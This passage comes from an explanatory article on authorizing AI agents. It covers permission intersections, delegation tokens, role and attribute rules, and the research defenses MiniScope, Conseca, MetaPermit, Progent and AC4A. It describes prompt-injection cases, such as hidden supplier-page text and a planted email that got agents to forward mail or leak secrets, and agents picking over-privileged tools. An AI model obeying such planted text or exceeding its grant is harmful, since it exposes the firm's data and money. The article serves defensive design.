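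In Vuppala's design, the agent also never has the authority to make the final change. A separate service makes it, using the details in the approved record rather than anything the agent sends. If Dana approves a change to 36 pumps, a steered assistant can't turn it into 3 afterwards. The service also rechecks that she is eligible, in case she has moved to another team since she asked.

Single-use tokens make retries slightly harder to handle. If the order system saves the proposal but its reply gets lost, the assistant will try again. The system should recognise the repeat and return the original reference number. Otherwise a proposal to reduce the order by four might count twice and leave Dana with 32 pumps instead of 36.

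South and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), with separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation between them. They also suggested translating users' plain-language permissions into structured rules that an auditor can inspect. That would suit Dana, who is more likely to write "sort out the pump order" than to list operations. But the translation can go wrong, so she should confirm the resulting rules as well as her own sentence.

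### The intersection rule

Several people have a say in what the assistant may do. Dana's managers decide what she may do herself. The people who run the assistant set a *ceiling*, the most it may ever do for anyone. Dana gives it a grant for the task, and the owner of each set of data decides what to allow agents. The assistant should be able to do only what all of them permit:

allowed = person's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task grant ∩ data owner's rules

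The symbol ∩ means *intersection*, the items that appear in every set. Dana may perform 12 operations in the firm's order system and the restricted parts database, not counting reading the supplier's public page, which anyone can do. The ceiling allows 7 of the 12, and the task needs 3 of those 7. The owner of the parts database doesn't let any agent perform one of those 3, which leaves the agent with 2.

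| Operations that Dana may perform | Number | What stops the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Create, edit or cancel an order; approve a small payment; download a part drawing | 5 | The ceiling |
| Read a supplier's delivery history; export open orders; add a note; message a supplier | 4 | The grant, because this task doesn't need them |
| Look up a part in the restricted database | 1 | The database owner |
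| Read the pump order; propose a change to one of its lines | 2 | Nothing |

These numbers understate how much the grant narrows access. If Dana's team has 200 open orders, "read an order" amounts to 200 permissions, one for each order, and the grant includes only one of them.

None of these people can widen what the others allow. Even if Dana is in a hurry, she can't let the assistant approve a payment, because the ceiling excludes payments. If an administrator adds payments to the ceiling by mistake, the assistant still can't make one while it works on the pumps, because the grant doesn't include payments. The assistant gets a power it shouldn't have only if several people make the same mistake.

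That protection weakens if one person defines all the sets, or if the firm copies one set from another. Automatically granting "whatever the ceiling allows" adds no restriction beyond the ceiling, and in Dana's case it would leave the assistant with 6 operations instead of 2.

The rule also stops the assistant from checking the restricted database for a replacement pump. The assistant should tell Dana it couldn't check, and she can look up the part herself. If she then pastes the database entry into the chat, she defeats the owner's rule, and the intersection won't stop her because she is allowed to read the entry.

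An employee's request for her own payslip fits the rule if the firm treats "get my own payslip" as a single operation. She has a right to that operation, though not to the salary database, so the request can meet all four conditions.

### Chains of agents

When one agent passes work to another, the intersection also includes the second agent's ceiling and a new, smaller grant. Adding a set to an intersection can only shrink the result or leave it the same, so each agent in a chain can narrow the authority it received but never widen it.

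In Dana's case, the assistant might ask a document agent to compare the order with the supplier's notice. The assistant has permission to read the order and to propose a change, but it passes on only the permission to read. If hidden text in the notice fools the document agent, that agent still can't propose a change. If the notice is in German and the document agent sends it to a translation agent, it needs to pass on the text but no permissions.

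The system must stop a dishonest or confused agent from expanding its own permissions. One method is to make every agent get a new token from the authorization server, which refuses anything the previous token didn't cover. This is easy to understand, but it adds a delay at every hand-off, and delegation stops if the server is down.

Google researchers published a design in 2014 that avoids the extra trips, with tokens called *macaroons*. It uses a one-way function H, like the one that produces the fingerprints on the water technician's licence. The issuer has a secret key and computes a first fingerprint:

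f₀ = H(key, token)

To add a restriction such as "read only", an agent computes the next fingerprint from the previous one:

f₁ = H(f₀, "read only")

It then passes on the token, the restriction and f₁, but not f₀. The next agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove "read only" because that would require f₀, which it can't work out from f₁. The issuer knows the key, so it can recompute the whole sequence and reject a token if the last fingerprint doesn't match.

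Token Exchange can record a chain of delegation by placing one actor inside another, so that a token shows the document agent acting for the assistant acting for Dana. But the standard requires a system that receives the token to ignore the earlier actors and consider only the current actor and the token's main contents when it decides whether to allow a request. The record therefore helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't reduce the agent's authority. The authorization server has to do that when it issues each token.

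NIST lists a further specification, Transaction Tokens, among the work still in development. It is meant to carry the details of an authorization along a chain and help ensure that the authorization narrows on the way. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, tells companies whose designs depend on deep chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

That makes some popular advice harder to follow than it sounds. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet recommends dividing a job among several agents and giving each only the privileges its part needs (MeriTalk, 2026). Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports related advice from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They advise that no single agent should have access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and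 a way to communicate with outsiders all at once.

Splitting the work among agents reduces what any one of them can do if someone manipulates it. But it also creates more hand-offs, and agents that can message each other freely can combine the access the firm had divided among them. Restricting what the messages can contain reduces this risk. If the document agent can return only a quantity and a date, text on the supplier's page can still make it return the wrong quantity, but the agent can't pass an instruction about invoices to the assistant.

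### Should an agent inherit its user's rights?

Companies have spent years deciding which employees may open which documents, and many would like their agents to reuse those decisions. In guidance that Help Net Security describes, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon and Eric Johnson of SANS recommend using the company's existing role or attribute rules to limit each search to what the user may already see. The search system should filter the results before they reach the model, which can't reveal a document it never received. Telling the model to keep some documents from some users is much weaker, because a user may get the model to ignore the instruction.

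Aaron Beardslee, who manages threat research at the security company Securonix, also suggests running an agent under an existing user account and enforcing its limits through that account's permissions and roles, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*. He sets further limits on his own agents, including which machines they can contact.

Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, took the opposite position at a Washington conference on 21 October 2026. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said, according to MeriTalk. He thinks today's models aren't mature enough, though he made an exception for organisations with good risk management and well-protected networks.

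Some of this disagreement disappears if inherited rights are treated as an upper limit. Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule is that an agent shouldn't be able to retrieve a record that its user couldn't. Rojas could accept that and still want his agent to have far less access than he does. A firm can apply both limits by keeping the person's rights and the agent's ceiling as separate sets and allowing only the access that appears in both. The remaining dispute is whether an agent should start with all of its user's access or none.

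Starting with the user's rights makes most sense when the agent only searches documents and answers the person who asked. If Dana wants to know what the firm once agreed with the supplier about partial deliveries, nobody can list the right files in advance, because the answer may be in an old email or the minutes of a meeting. She could have found it herself with enough time, and only she sees the answer. Reusing her rights also means the firm doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions, since the assistant loses access to a project's folder when she leaves the project and loses hers.

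Even when an agent only searches, letting it inherit a person's permissions works only if those permissions are right, and they often aren't. An employee may have had access to a folder of redundancy plans for years without knowing it existed. An agent that searches everything she can open may include those plans in an answer about next year's budget. NIST notes that broad roles and permissions left over from old jobs are still common, and that agents search faster and try more routes than people do.

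Reading is also less harmless when the agent has a way to send data out, as the assistant in the Copilot demonstration did.

Rojas has the better argument for anything that changes a record, spends money or contacts an outsider. These operations are few enough to list, so starting an agent with no permissions adds little work, and a mistake can be hard to undo. Dana may approve payments because the firm trusts her judgement about invoices, and her assistant doesn't gain that judgement when it gets her role. The argument is even stronger for security leads like Rojas, whose accounts can probably change other people's access, while a junior clerk's may only open a few shared folders.

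Rojas was also cautious because he doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and report back. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and said that a person must always be in the loop. If Rojas is right about staffing, narrow permissions matter more, because nobody will be watching when an agent uses broad permissions.

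A firm can set different defaults for different kinds of access. Dana's assistant could inherit her right to read the team's ordinary files, as long as the results go only to her, but need a specific grant for every change, payment and outside message. The assistant should not inherit her access to the restricted parts database, because the database's owner has refused agents.

### NIST's project

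The standards in this section come from different groups, and a firm has to make them work together. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples from commercial products, wants to show firms how to do this. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project on identifying agents, authorizing them, linking them to the people they act for, logging what they do, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. Their candidate standards include OAuth; SPIFFE, which gives running programs their own cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which can create and cancel identities across many systems.

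The paper limited the first phase to agents inside an organisation, where the owner can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses. Its three suggested examples were office assistants like Dana's, agents that analyse security data, and agents that write and release software. Agents from untrusted outside sources were out of scope, so the project as first planned wouldn't have helped Services Australia with its Medicare portal.

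Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's four authors, said the centre had received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Respondents disagreed over whether agents need new standards or extensions of the old ones, and more of them favoured extensions. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of work. Since February, the centre has also decided to look at agents that act for consumers.

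On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They call for every agent to have an identity separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as Vuppala's application did by blocking the agent from changing permissions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle.

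On 15 September NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on keeping identity and access tokens away from attackers. They are for organisations in general, not just those that use agents.

The demonstration has hardly begun. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an announcement for a conference session on 10 November, called the project "planned". The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis, but the page still listed the project description as a later step. The centre eventually intends to publish a practice guide with example systems and build details from its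 laboratory.

The guide may not settle the dispute over inheritance. Booth and colleagues excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and a model answers from them. If that exclusion stands, the demonstration will cover assistants that change orders but not those that only search files. Dana's firm will then have to decide for itself whether Dana's assistant should search everything she can open.

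## Writing the permission rules

Dana's firm has decided that her assistant needs a ceiling on its access and a separate grant for each task. Someone still has to write these limits as rules that the order system can check in a fraction of a second, without a person interpreting them. The firm can base the rules on roles, attributes or both, and it can write them in advance or have software derive them from each task.

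### One rule in two forms

A role system keeps two lists. One shows which roles each user holds, and the other shows which permissions each role carries. A permission is an action on a kind of resource, such as proposing a change to an order. When a user signs in, she activates some of the roles she holds, and the system allows a request if at least one active role carries the permission:

allow(u, p) if there is a role r with r ∈ active(u) and (r, p) ∈ PA

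Here u is the user, p is the permission, and PA is the list that matches roles to permissions. Activation is useful because Dana may hold one role for planning and another for approving payments. If she activates only the planning role, a mistake in the order system can't result in a payment.

For the assistant, the firm could create a role called "order-reconciler":

```
order-assistant    holds     order-reconciler
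order-reconciler   carries   read-order
order-reconciler   carries   propose-line-change
```

The role doesn't include permission to make payments, so the assistant can't pay an invoice. But it can propose a change to any order in the firm, including other teams' orders. The firm could limit this by creating a role for each order, but an administrator would then have to keep creating and deleting roles.

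An attribute rule is a condition on the requester, the agent, the resource, the action and the circumstances:

```
allow if
  person.team  =  order.team
  agent.type   =  "order-assistant"
  order.id     =  grant.order
  action       in {"read", "propose-line-change"}
  time         <  grant.expiry
```

Every line has to be true, so if Dana moves to another team, the assistant loses access to the pump order.

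A correct rule can still lose some of its limits before it reaches the system that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the software that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and lets the agent write to anyone. Dana's firm would have the same problem if its tokens contained only "may propose changes" and not the order number. Zhou and Zhang propose testing whether the finished system allows only what the approved rule allows.

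### Why roles multiply

Suppose the firm has 10 departments, 4 grades and 3 sites, and access depends on all three. Each role covers one combination, so the firm may need 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 roles. If access later also depends on whether someone is on shift, it may need 240. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role Based Access Control*, warn that a large organisation can end up with thousands of roles this way.

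An attribute system stores each person's grade, department and site, and a rule can combine them. For example, a single rule can let staff at grade 3 or above open their own department's orders at their own site. To get the same result with roles, an administrator would have to give the right permission to 60 of the 120 roles.

Attribute rules save work only if the firm's policy has a pattern. If each of the 120 combinations needs its own unrelated list of permissions, the attribute rules must also cover 120 separate cases. Kuhn and colleagues put the worst case at 2ⁿ rules for n attributes, or 1,024 rules for ten yes-or-no attributes. Most firms' policies are probably far more regular than that.

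Keeping the facts accurate also takes work, and the people who do it may not know which permissions depend on those facts. A personnel clerk who corrects Dana's site code for tax reasons could give or remove her access to a system the clerk has never heard of. NIST has published a separate guide on the subject. According to MeriTalk, it covers how agencies should prepare attributes, secure them and make sure they are true.

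Attribute-based rules also make it harder to see who can reach what. If an auditor asks who can approve payments, a role system can list the roles that carry the permission and the people who hold them. Kuhn and colleagues call this review critical for organisations that must determine their risk from employees' access. With attributes, the auditor has to evaluate the rules for every employee, and the answer may change with the time of day or an employee's location.

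A firm can get much of the benefit of each method by using roles to set the outer limit and attributes only to narrow it. The list of people who hold a role then still includes everyone who might get access, even if the attribute rules refuse some of them most of the time. Noyan proposes something similar for company agents in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A role sets the outer limit, a classifier works out which permissions the current task needs, and a further list forbids certain combinations of permissions.

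### Separation of duties

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. A clerk who can both prepare a payment and approve it can pay herself. Under *separation of duties*, whoever prepares a payment or a permission change may not approve it. A firm can enforce this by never letting one person hold both roles, or by checking each payment as it comes:

approver(payment) ≠ preparer(payment)

The check on each payment suits a small office, where Dana and a colleague can approve each other's payments but not their own.

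A rule that requires different identities to prepare and review a payment needs a change when agents do the work. Suppose Dana has one agent that prepares payments and another that reviews them. They have different identities, so the payment passes the check, but Dana is the only person involved, which defeats the purpose of Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys. If she is dishonest, she can instruct both agents. If she has misread the order, both will probably start from her mistake. If the agents run on the same model and read the same supplier page, hidden text that fools one may well fool the other.

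The rule should therefore compare the people the agents act for:

person(approver) ≠ person(preparer)

The firm can apply this rule if its delegation tokens name the person behind each agent. A reviewing agent is still useful because it may catch a wrong account number that Dana would miss, but its agreement shouldn't count as an approval. The rule matters even more for permission changes, since an agent that could propose and approve a change to its own ceiling would effectively have no ceiling.

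For the most serious actions, such as deleting backups or giving someone administrator rights, the firm should require two people to confirm, each on a device that no agent controls. This is slow, and the firm will want to keep the list of such actions short so that both people actually read what they approve.

Agents can also jointly exceed a limit that each one obeys. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user gets two items. Similarly, if Dana's firm requires a second approver for payments above $5,000, two agents could each pay $4,000 towards the same order without a second person reviewing it.

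The payment rule therefore needs a running total for the whole order. The system has to check the remaining amount and reserve the payment in a single step, because otherwise two agents could both find the same $4,000 unspent. If a payment times out, the money should stay reserved until someone learns whether it went through. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) covers a related problem at the design stage, when a company can look for risky combinations of its agents' permissions across departments and redesign them or add approvals.

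### One goal, several plans

These rules all depend on the firm knowing which permissions a task needs, but those permissions can change with the plan an agent chooses. If Dana's assistant plans to export every open order to an outside analysis service, a system that grants only the permissions each plan needs will still let it read all the orders and send them out, because the system doesn't check the plan itself.

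Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Write A(π) for the permissions that plan π needs and G for the agent's current grant. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

meaning that everything the plan needs is already in the grant. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific addition or offer a less complete result. Since it may have to look around before it can plan at all, they also suggest a small grant for exploration, with a separate request for anything more. Dana's assistant could read the order and the notice, find that four pumps are missing, and only then ask to do something about it.

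Agents don't reliably choose the less intrusive option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, though a weaker one would have sufficed. Parkinson and colleagues want agents to weigh privilege while they plan, because a check at the moment of action comes after the agent has picked its tool.

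Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. To find out whether the missing pumps are coming separately, the assistant could read the supplier's delivery history or send the supplier a message. Reading the history exposes other deliveries to the assistant, while sending a message reveals something about the firm's business to an outsider. Neither plan's permissions are a subset of the other's, so someone has to decide which risk matters more before either plan can be called the least intrusive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of agents' tool choices, discards cases where the difference in privilege is ambiguous. Its scores therefore measure how agents handle the clear cases.

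### Rules by hand and rules from the task

People can review a hand-written rule before anyone relies on it, and the same request gets the same answer every time. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the tasks. A rule that suits reconciling an order may give too little access to a planner preparing an audit and too much to one who only wants a delivery date.

The alternative is to have software derive a narrower rule from each request or plan. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes such a system for coding agents. A model predicts which permissions the task needs before any project files or tool output are available, and ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit on the task's permissions. An instruction hidden in a file can't raise that limit because the limit is set before the file is read. The drawback is that the model has to predict what the work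 will involve without access to the files.

Three other research systems leave different parts of the decision to a model. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model propose a plan, then calculates the permissions from that plan. Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), has a model write the rules for each task. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer five questions about each action, then uses a fixed table to turn the answers into a verdict.

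| System | What the model supplies | What ordinary software does | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A plan of the operations it wants to perform | Calculates the permissions, asks the user, checks each operation | Artificial requests for ten real applications |
| Conseca | A set of rules for the task | Checks each command against the rules | 20 file and email tasks on a Linux computer |
| MetaPermit | Five answers about each action | Looks up the verdict in a fixed table | 157 tasks and 7,545 attack cases |

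### MiniScope

MiniScope uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. Each scope allows certain operations, and one scope ranks above another if it allows everything the other does and more. Given a plan, MiniScope picks the set of scopes s that minimises

Σ cost(s) · x(s)

where x(s) is 1 if it picks the scope and 0 if it doesn't, on condition that the chosen scopes cover every operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

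Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation doesn't always allow the fewest operations overall. Suppose a plan needs operations A and B. One scope allows A and one other operation, a second allows B and two others, and a third allows A, B and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for A and the narrowest for B allows five operations in total, while the third scope alone allows four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one scope that can authorize them.

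MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope she hasn't already granted. She can allow it once, for the session or always. MiniScope also keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each operation before passing it on.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's calculation with language models that chose the scopes themselves. The commercial models found a minimal set 70–83% of the time and the open-weight models 20–34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 12% more operations than MiniScope's, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 47% more and Qwen3-30B's 119% more. Some choices were too narrow to complete the task, but the commercial models rarely made this mistake outside Outlook, where the scopes have misleading names.

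These were 2025 models, and current ones may do better. They were also graded against MiniScope's own calculation, so none could score higher than MiniScope. Its set of permissions is minimal only in the number of operations it allows, so permission to delete a message counts the same as permission to list folders. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another measure, but someone would have to decide how much worse deleting a message is than listing folders.

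The calculation adds little delay. Tasks across several applications took about 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 4.9 without it. When GPT-5 chose the scopes, the same tasks took 20.5 seconds and cost roughly six cents more per request. Interruptions take more of the user's time than the calculation does. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. At 20 tasks a day, Dana would get between 4 and 12 interruptions.

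MiniScope also can't be more precise than the scopes it works with. If the firm's order system offers only a broad scope such as "orders.write", the assistant could still change any order, including those unrelated to its task.

### Conseca

Conseca gives a model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and facts that the developer considers safe, such as usernames and folder names. The model doesn't see the contents of emails or files, so an attacker can't use those to influence it. For each command, the model writes a rule that limits the command's arguments and gives a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then enforces the rules.

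When the task was to answer urgent work emails, the model allowed Alice's agent to send mail only if it came from her account, went to addresses at her company, and had "urgent" in the subject line. The model did not allow it to delete any mail.

Tsai and Bagdasarian ran the same agent on 20 tasks, five times each, under different rules. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.2 with a fixed rule that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed rule against changing anything, because every task involved writing something.

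Conseca's advantage over the fixed rules was in which actions it blocked. The researchers planted an email that asked for all messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to another employee. An agent without rules forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to do what her urgent emails asked. The evidence is encouraging but thin because it comes from a single planted email and 20 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. They also counted completed tasks but did not measure how many unnecessary permissions the rules contained.

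They give no detailed figures for overhead, saying only that writing the rules can take seconds per task. Google Cloud has since adopted the design in its platform for company agents, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. The adoption shows that Google finds the design practical, but not how often the rules it produces are right.

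### MetaPermit

In MetaPermit, the model can't write rules. Before each action, it answers five multiple-choice questions:

- Does the user want something done, or is she just talking?
- Is her goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or reveal private data?
- Does the tool serve her goal?
- Do the details, such as the recipient or the amount, fit her request?

Fixed rules determine from the answers whether an action is allowed. They block any action whose tool or details don't fit the request, and any risky action if the goal is ambiguous or the action isn't essential. The five questions have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of answers, few enough for an auditor to read in an afternoon, and the rules allow 8 of them. In effect, this is an attribute system in which a model estimates the attributes.

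If the supplier's page contained an instruction for Dana's assistant to pay an invoice, the model's answer should be that the payment tool doesn't serve her goal of reconciling a count, and the rules would block the payment.

Ma and colleagues tested the system with two open-weight models on tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. With Qwen3-235B, attacks succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit, but the share of completed tasks fell from 62% to 50%. With MiniMax-M2.7, only 2.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The benchmark counted six successful attacks against MetaPermit with this model, but Ma and colleagues found that the agent had only mentioned the planted instruction in its reasoning without acting on it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gave weaker protection, and 1.5% of attacks succeeded.

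MetaPermit greatly reduced completion of open-ended tasks, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-235B completed 45% of a set of shopping tasks without a defence and 9% with MetaPermit. On a set of GitHub tasks, its completion rate fell from 69% to 19%. It completed even fewer tasks with the two rival defences in the study. Ma and colleagues drew their five questions from AgentDojo, the older benchmark in the test, where MetaPermit preserved most of the agent's usefulness. This may be because the questions fit those tasks better.

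Fixed rules didn't make the verdicts fully predictable either. When Ma and colleagues submitted 50 requests 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict all 20 times for only 42% of them, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly. MetaPermit also needs the model's answers for every new action, which adds delay and cost. Ma and colleagues list reducing both as future work.

### When the model gets the limits wrong

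Zhu and colleagues object to letting a model write security rules at all, because it may misunderstand the task, and telling it to grant as few permissions as possible doesn't guarantee that it will.

Conseca's rules for the urgent emails show that this is a fair worry, because they have two problems that a user who read only the model's explanation would not have noticed. According to the explanation, recipients must be on a list of work contacts, but the rule as printed accepts any address containing "@work.com". That includes employees who aren't on the list and outside addresses whose domain begins with "work.com". The rule is also too strict, because it would block a reply to an email headed "Server down", however urgent.

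Keeping the model away from untrusted text helps against attackers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. The separation can also fail if the user pastes untrusted text into her request. If Dana copied in the supplier's whole email, Conseca would treat its hidden instruction as coming from her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) similarly notes that a manipulated prompt may request more authority than the user intended.

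People also write bad limits. Zhu and colleagues checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six with more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although it was advertised as only reading it. To improve on what a firm has now, a model's rules only have to be better than a standing permission that somebody chose once for every task.

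People notice a rule that is too narrow sooner than one that is too wide, which is the reason for fail-safe defaults. A test that counts only completed tasks also misses rules that are too wide, and would reward a model for granting too much. Surapani and colleagues say the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems. They want tests to report wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and delay, as well as how many attacks a system stops. The results for MiniScope, Conseca and MetaPermit come from different tasks and measures, so they can't show which of the three is best.

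The intersection rule removes most of the danger. If people write the ceiling by hand and the model may only choose limits within it, even the model's worst mistake gives the assistant no more access than the ceiling alone would. Dana's firm could write the rules on payments, restricted data and approvals itself, and let the model work out which order and which supplier page today's task needs. A bad guess might expose another of her team's orders, but it couldn't let the assistant pay an invoice.

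That protection lasts only as long as the ceiling stays low. Once the derived rules have worked well for a few months, someone at the firm will probably suggest adding payments to the ceiling, arguing that the software always narrows it anyway. If the firm does so, a bad guess by the software could let the agent pay an invoice.

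## Enforcing the rules while the agent works

A rule against payments protects Dana's firm only if something blocks the payment when her assistant requests it. The easiest option is to write "never approve payments" in the assistant's prompt. That's worth doing, because the model will then waste less time on requests that would fail, but it isn't an access control, because the model would be enforcing the restriction on itself. If hidden text on the supplier's page can make the model act as though Dana wants the invoice paid, it can probably also make the model act as though the rule doesn't apply.

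Complete mediation requires that every protected operation pass a check, whichever tool or program starts it, and that the agent have no way to alter the check or its rules. A firm can meet the second condition and still fail the first. For example, if the order system blocks payments from the assistant, but the assistant can run commands on a computer that stores the finance team's password, it can use that password to get around the check without tampering with it.

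### One request, five places to check it

Suppose the assistant tries to change the pump order from 40 to 36. The model produces a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text such as `propose_change(order="pump-order", quantity=36)`, and other software carries it out. A check between the two can compare the tool's name and the details of the call (its *arguments*) with the rules before the call runs. But it can't determine what the tool will do once it runs. If the call is `run_script("reconcile.sh")`, the check has only the script's name, and the script might open any file on the computer. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may also start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so an old rule would still allow the call.

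The order system has better information about the order, including which team it belongs to and whether the supplier has already shipped it. Its check also applies however the request arrives. But once the system has released the order's details, it can't control where the assistant sends them.

Some systems have no tools for agents, so the assistant has to use a web browser as Dana would. ceLLMate, which Zhou and Zhang's survey covers, intercepts the requests a browser sends to websites. A check at this point can block sites unrelated to the task. But "Save" and "Pay" may send similar-looking requests to the same site, so someone has to work out in advance which request means which action.

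The operating system can confine the program that runs a tool. AgentBound, another system in the survey, does this for programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Confinement stops the script from opening a forbidden file, whatever the script is called. It controls orders much less precisely, because the operating system may treat the order system as just one network connection, and it can't distinguish the pump order from any other.

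Finally, the firm can keep the order system's credential in a separate store. In a design called SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a custodian program that holds the credential carries it out. The assistant never gets a password it could use for something else. This doesn't restrict actions that need no credential, such as posting text on a public website.

A firm will usually want several of these checks, but combining them can leave a gap. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave an agent small coding tasks, some of which required uploading a status report to an approved service. A sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm they measured but also blocked the legitimate uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another.

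Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks in which hidden text told the agent to include a secret, because the rule restricted only where a request could go, not what it could contain.

Inspecting the contents of uploads helped only partly. Blocking any upload that contained a full line from a file of secrets didn't disrupt the ordinary tasks, but two attacks got past the rule by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A stricter rule that fixed exactly what the report could contain stopped an attack but also refused a legitimate report because of its formatting. When the rule ignored formatting differences, it accepted the legitimate report and still stopped the attack. The study used one small model, and the last result rests on one attack and one ordinary task, so it shows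 that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

The timing of a check also matters, because Dana's firm may narrow the assistant's authority while a proposal waits in a queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the system reaches the queued order, it rejects it because the approval is out of date. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but an order system could compare version numbers in the same way just before it changes an order.

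### Rules about tools and rules about resources

Researchers at Berkeley and two other universities developed Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. In an example from the *Progent* paper (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so a model proposes wider rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack.

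Letting a model widen the rules would be risky if nothing checked its proposals. Write P for the current rules, P′ for the proposed ones, and A(P) for the set of tool calls that P allows. Progent accepts a change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. A logic program called a solver tests this, so the answer doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Anything wider needs approval from a person or from settings chosen in advance. In the example, one of the recent messages contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the text fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the proposal is an expansion and goes to the approver. If the approver refuses it, Progent blocks the email and returns an error message, and the agent can still post the summary.

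AC4A attaches permissions to the things an agent can reach, not to its tools. Suppose Dana's assistant can get at orders in three ways: a tool that reads one order, a tool that exports a team's orders, and the order system's web page. With rules about tools, the firm has to write a suitable limit for each:

```
read_order      allow when order = "pump-order"
export_orders   forbid
browser         (someone has to remember this one)
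```

With a rule about the resource, it writes one:

```
allow  read  on  Team(planning)::Order(pump-order)
```

Each application's developers supply a function that translates a call into the permissions it needs. Reading the pump order requires the permission above. Exporting the team's orders requires permission to read all of them, which the assistant lacks, so AC4A refuses the call. If the firm adds a fourth tool, the permission can stay the same, but someone has to write the translation for the new tool.

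When a request covers several resources, AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has from those it needs. If an assistant has permission to read June's orders but requests both June's and July's, it still lacks July's, so the whole request fails. The user can then see that permission for July is missing and decide whether to grant it.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) applies the same permissions to web pages. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources, and AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts the agent may not access before the agent receives the page. In the main demonstration, an agent could read a calendar for June but not for July. It could see flights but could not book one until the user allowed that particular booking, and it then needed another permission to read a credit card.

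Resource permissions are easier to keep consistent, but AC4A can't yet express some useful limits. To allow only checkouts below $200, it would have to treat them as a separate resource from other checkouts. Progent can compare the amount in a tool call with a limit. Dana's firm could use resource permissions to control which orders the assistant may touch and tool rules to limit the quantities it may propose.

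### Labels that follow the data

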